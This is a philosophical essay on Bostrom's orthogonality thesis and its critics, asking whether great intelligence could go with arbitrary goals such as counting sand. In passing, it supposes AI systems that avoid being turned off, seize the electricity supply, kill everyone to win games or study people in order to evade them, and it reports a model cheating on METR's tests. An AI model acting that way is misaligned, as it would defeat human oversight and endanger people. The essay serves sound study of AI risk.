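The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pointed out that we can easily imagine an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It needn't care about food, company or reputation, as an evolved creature probably would. It could still be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because an agent can search for the best plan in the same way whatever its goal is.

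In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is good, and that learning this would make it want what is good. The sand counter would then realise that its life was pointless and stop. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone would block this objection, but Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

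- **A stronger desire could win.** Suppose that believing one ought to help people does create some desire to help them. An agent with a strong enough desire to count sand would still count sand.
- **The agent might never acquire the belief.** Even a very high level of intelligence might not bring with it the kind of belief that motivates by itself.
- **The agent might not have beliefs or desires at all.** Someone might build a system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to either, and it might still pursue whatever goal its builders chose.

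The second possibility is the one that critics are most likely to dispute, since they think intelligence does bring such beliefs.

The thesis can be true even if some goals are objectively bad. Bostrom discussed Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, and took no stand on whether the man is irrational. He needed only the claim that the man might be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in the relevant sense. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand them. A realist like Parfit can therefore accept the thesis and say that the sand counter is very good at pursuing a worthless goal. Nor does the thesis support the Humean view that no final goal is contrary to reason, because someone can be good at pursuing a goal whether or not the goal is reasonable.

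The thesis also doesn't establish which goals intelligent agents are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts it as a claim about what is possible in theory, but argues that people switch from this to a stronger claim and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

### Whether anyone could build a clever sand counter

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient. Other goals are too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check what it was. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less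 any of the remaining goals.

His main argument goes roughly as follows, if we apply it to sand:

1. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI pursues whatever earns it rewards. If it got a reward for every grain counted, it would be extremely good at counting sand.
2. Suppose an agent like AIXI set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would count sand as well as possible. If it succeeded, the result would be an intelligent sand counter. It doesn't matter that the designer is imaginary, because the machine isn't.
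3. So anyone who says that an intelligent sand counter can't exist has to say that this designer would fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail, even with a million years, enormous resources and a strong motive to build one.
4. A society can itself act like an agent. So they also have to say that a rich society that badly wanted the sand counted couldn't organise an efficient count.

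The last claim is very hard to believe. If a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they counted the sand on Boracay, people would probably do it rather well. But they would be counting to survive, so a critic could say this shows only that counting sand can be an instrumental goal. Armstrong answers by putting the threat and the worker inside one machine. One part checks the count and punishes the other if it falls short, so the machine as a whole reliably pursues the goal of counting sand. He adds that a humanlike worker would probably soon adopt the goal as its own.

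Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent program whose goal is to count grains of sand. The program would query the oracle for the plan that leads to the most counted grains and then carry it out. A critic who rejects this example has to say either that nobody could build an oracle, or that the oracle knows what is worth doing and the program is too limited to understand it. In the second case, the pair would still be very effective at counting sand.

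Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for machines that people might build. Every superintelligence might end up with one of a small set of goals, or there might just be some large categories of goals that none could have. He finds the first very unlikely, because it would require that designers who wanted a machine to count sand always failed to stop its goal from changing as it became more intelligent. He quotes a commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He thinks the second possibility is harder to rule out, and doesn't claim to have proved that people could build an agent with any given goal.

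### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use of the thesis in a well-known argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds. People can think about their goals and change them, so a machine with much more general intelligence should be able to do this too. The second premise is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

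Supporters of the argument could use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a merely instrumental chess program would never consider anything except the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take a wider view and notice, for example, that it could win more games by taking over the electricity supply. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view as a general does would stop before asking whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

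Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. According to people who worry about such machines, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently couldn't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is more honourable to win by superior play than by bribery. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

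The example of the general doesn't quite support them, though. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she is judging an instrumental goal by a further goal. She might never ask whether the war is worth winning. A program that plans to take over the electricity supply is also thinking about means. So there may be a principled line between questions the program's final goal can help it answer and the question of whether to have that goal.

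### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but he expects that it would usually keep it. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, its current goal would usually be better.

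There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The first machine gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that the machine's original goal would then have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply making paperclips. As with the Humean reply about the juror, one can always describe the change this way afterwards, so the description doesn't rule out that a purely intellectual discovery caused it.

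Häggström also answers the charge that it is arbitrary which thoughts the Go program can have. He distinguishes being able to *consider* whether a claim is true from being able to *conclude* that it is. A superintelligent machine could consider any claim that people can. But it would be less likely than most of us to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If the claims about honour and promises are false, rejecting them doesn't make a machine less intelligent.

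Häggström argues that such claims are false for the Go program by interpreting them in terms of its goal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility for the program, as long as it wins just as many games. This interpretation works for the word "utility", but not for the claim that some things are more important than winning at Go. Anyone who says this means that those things are more important *whatever the program's goal is*. A realist thinks the claim is true in that sense, so the comparison with green cheese can't settle the matter.

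Häggström accepts that his reasoning would mostly fail if three claims were all true. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He is sceptical about the combination, but he admits that his reply to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips.

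### Whether the definition is a choice of values

People use "intelligent" as a compliment as well as a description. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) conclude that any definition of intelligence involves a choice about what to value. They call one view the "instrumentality thesis", which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They point out that we could instead define intelligence to include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Machines built to be intelligent in that sense could question the goals people gave them. They think the choice of definition is partly a choice between subservient machines and machines that help us decide what to aim at.

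We don't have to adopt the instrumental definition of intelligence. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to predict what different systems would do, and a system with terrible goals may still be powerful. Someone choosing a colleague or a judge might reasonably prefer a broader definition. But a definition doesn't determine what people build. A company could define intelligence instrumentally, call good judgment about goals "wisdom", and try to build machines with both.

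The instrumentality thesis is about what to call intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the two as the same. Even someone who refuses to call the sand counter intelligent can ask whether a superb planner could want only to count sand.

It would also be difficult to measure the ability to judge goals. Suppose an examiner asks candidates to rank counting sand, curing malaria and writing an opera as goals, then marks their rankings against her answer key. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, the key might be correct, but she would still need a way to check it. If there are no such facts, the test measures how closely each candidate agrees with her.

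She could instead ask candidates to predict which goals they would want after learning more and thinking carefully. The barrister who found that he hated arguing would do badly. A Humean could agree that such a test measures part of intelligence, because knowing what one will come to want helps one plan. But the grass counter might get full marks by correctly predicting that they would still want to count grass.

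### Whether intelligence needs values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence in the real world depends on values. In living things, the two evolved together. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its disgust is both a judgment that the berry is bad and an implicit prediction that it may be poisonous. Values also determine what an animal ignores. A mind that ignored nothing would have far too many possibilities to consider. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup> (about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) possible sequences of moves. Heylighen calls this the frame problem and thinks it can't be solved if intelligence is separated from values.

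This is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what matters, but things can matter in relation to a strange goal. The sand counter would pay attention to the tides and ignore the sunset, and a burglar looks for alarms where a guest would notice the paintings. Heylighen also argues that one rigid goal can't guide an agent through a complicated world, and that people cope because they have many competing values. That may be a reason to doubt that an agent with a single goal could do very well, but an agent's many values could all be bad.

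Heylighen also thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would propose using human flesh. But models can also learn about cheating from human text, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Heylighen says that models need training to refuse requests for help with making bombs, which suggests that a model can have the knowledge without reliably having the values. Even if every language model had decent values, other kinds of intelligent agent might lack them.

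Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an intelligent machine would have to reason about its final goals because people couldn't specify them in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether to count staples, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any paper. The machine would have to learn the answers, which seems to require a standard. If that standard is a further goal, then it was the machine's final goal all along. If there is no standard, the machine is only changing its goal arbitrarily. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He proposes that the machine can aim for overall coherence among its beliefs and possible goals, which is enough to guide its reasoning without being another goal.

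Petersen then tries to get from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out.
2. A machine can copy itself or build successors, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that carry on its goal.
3. The same is true in the other direction. The machine carries on the goals of the people who designed it, so it has to consider why they wanted paperclips.
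4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's goals either. So the machine will look for goals that fit with everyone's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is plausible, at least for a machine trying to find out what its instructions mean. The fourth is much weaker. A machine could study everyone's goals to work out what its designers meant by "paperclip" without adopting any of those goals, just as a translator can understand a love letter without sharing the writer's feelings. Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also granted that his argument might not cover a simple goal that someone could specify exactly. Counting grains of sand may be such a goal, though someone would have to define a grain and decide, for example, whether to include specks of shell.

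### If there are truths about what is worth wanting

Suppose there are truths of this kind, and one of them is that counting sand isn't worth doing. We can then ask whether a good enough reasoner would discover this, and whether discovering it would change what the reasoner wants. There are four combinations of answers:

| Would it discover the truth? | Would that change what it wants? | What the sand counter does | Who holds or describes this view |
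|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops counting | Kant, as Müller and Cannon describe him |
| Yes | No | Knows that counting is worthless and carries on | Realists who accept Hume's view of motivation |
| No | Yes | Would stop if it understood, but never does | Bostrom, as one way the orthogonality thesis could be true |
| No | No | Carries on, and would do so even if it knew | Hume, who denied that reason discovers ultimate ends or that beliefs alone motivate |

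Some of these philosophers are hard to place. Müller and Cannon lean towards the first row, since they argue that people revise their goals after reflection and act on the new ones. Mackie would have answered yes to the second question, but he didn't think there were any such truths. The orthogonality thesis is threatened only if the first row is true of nearly all possible intelligent agents. If any of the other rows describes a possible agent, there could be an intelligent sand counter.

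Whether a better reasoner would discover truths about value depends on how anyone discovers them. If Parfit was right that people recognise reasons with the same general ability that they use for advanced mathematics, we would expect a machine that is superb at mathematics to be good at recognising reasons too. That would make the intelligent sand-counter less plausible. A realist could say instead that people learn that agony is bad by suffering it. A machine that never suffers might then miss this truth however well it reasons.

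Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. This is weak evidence that a better reasoner would discover moral truths, because the models learn from people's writing about morality and could just be getting better at predicting what people will accept. A sand counter might also study human morality closely to find out who would try to stop it, without believing any of it.

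The second question is easier to test on a simple design. Suppose the sand counter scores each plan by the number of grains it expects to count. Hiring boats scores 5,000,000, and helping at the local hospital scores 0. If the sand counter then learns that helping at the hospital is far more worthwhile, the scores stay the same, so it still hires the boats. The discovery would change its plans only if the scoring rule already took account of what is worth doing.

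Someone who thinks that moral knowledge always motivates could reply that this machine doesn't really understand what it has learned. That would move the machine from the second row of the table to the third, but it would still hire the boats. To defend the first row, they would have to argue that no machine with such a scoring rule could be highly intelligent. Heylighen, with his argument about relevance, and Petersen, with his argument about unclear goals, try to show something like this, but neither argument seems to rule out a sand counter with many useful instrumental goals.

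Unlike this machine, people often start to want something when they see that it is worthwhile. But a Humean will again say that an earlier desire explains the new one.

### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose two people agree that a machine predicts the weather perfectly, wins every game it plays and will never stop counting sand. One calls it brilliant but unwise, and the other says that anything with a goal as silly as counting sand isn't truly intelligent. They agree about everything the machine can and will do, so they are only using the word "intelligent" differently, unless one of them is making a claim about what most people mean by it.

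The disagreement between the second and third rows may also be partly about words. One person says the machine knows that counting is worthless and doesn't care, and another says it can't fully know this because it doesn't care. If they agree about what the machine can say, predict and explain, they may differ only about how much the word "know" requires.

Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, which would make it invalid whichever sense is better. Supporters can repair it by using the instrumental sense throughout, but then they have to show that a machine with only that kind of intelligence could get out of human control, which is partly an engineering question. Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could do serious damage, but say that this would be a different problem from the one superintelligence is supposed to raise.

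Choosing a definition of "intelligence" cannot settle whether there are truths about what is worth wanting, or whether an agent could become extremely good at planning without becoming likely to revise its final goals. If "intelligent" includes having good judgment about goals, then every superintelligent machine has good judgment by definition, but we would still need to find out whether a machine that could outwit us was intelligent in that sense.
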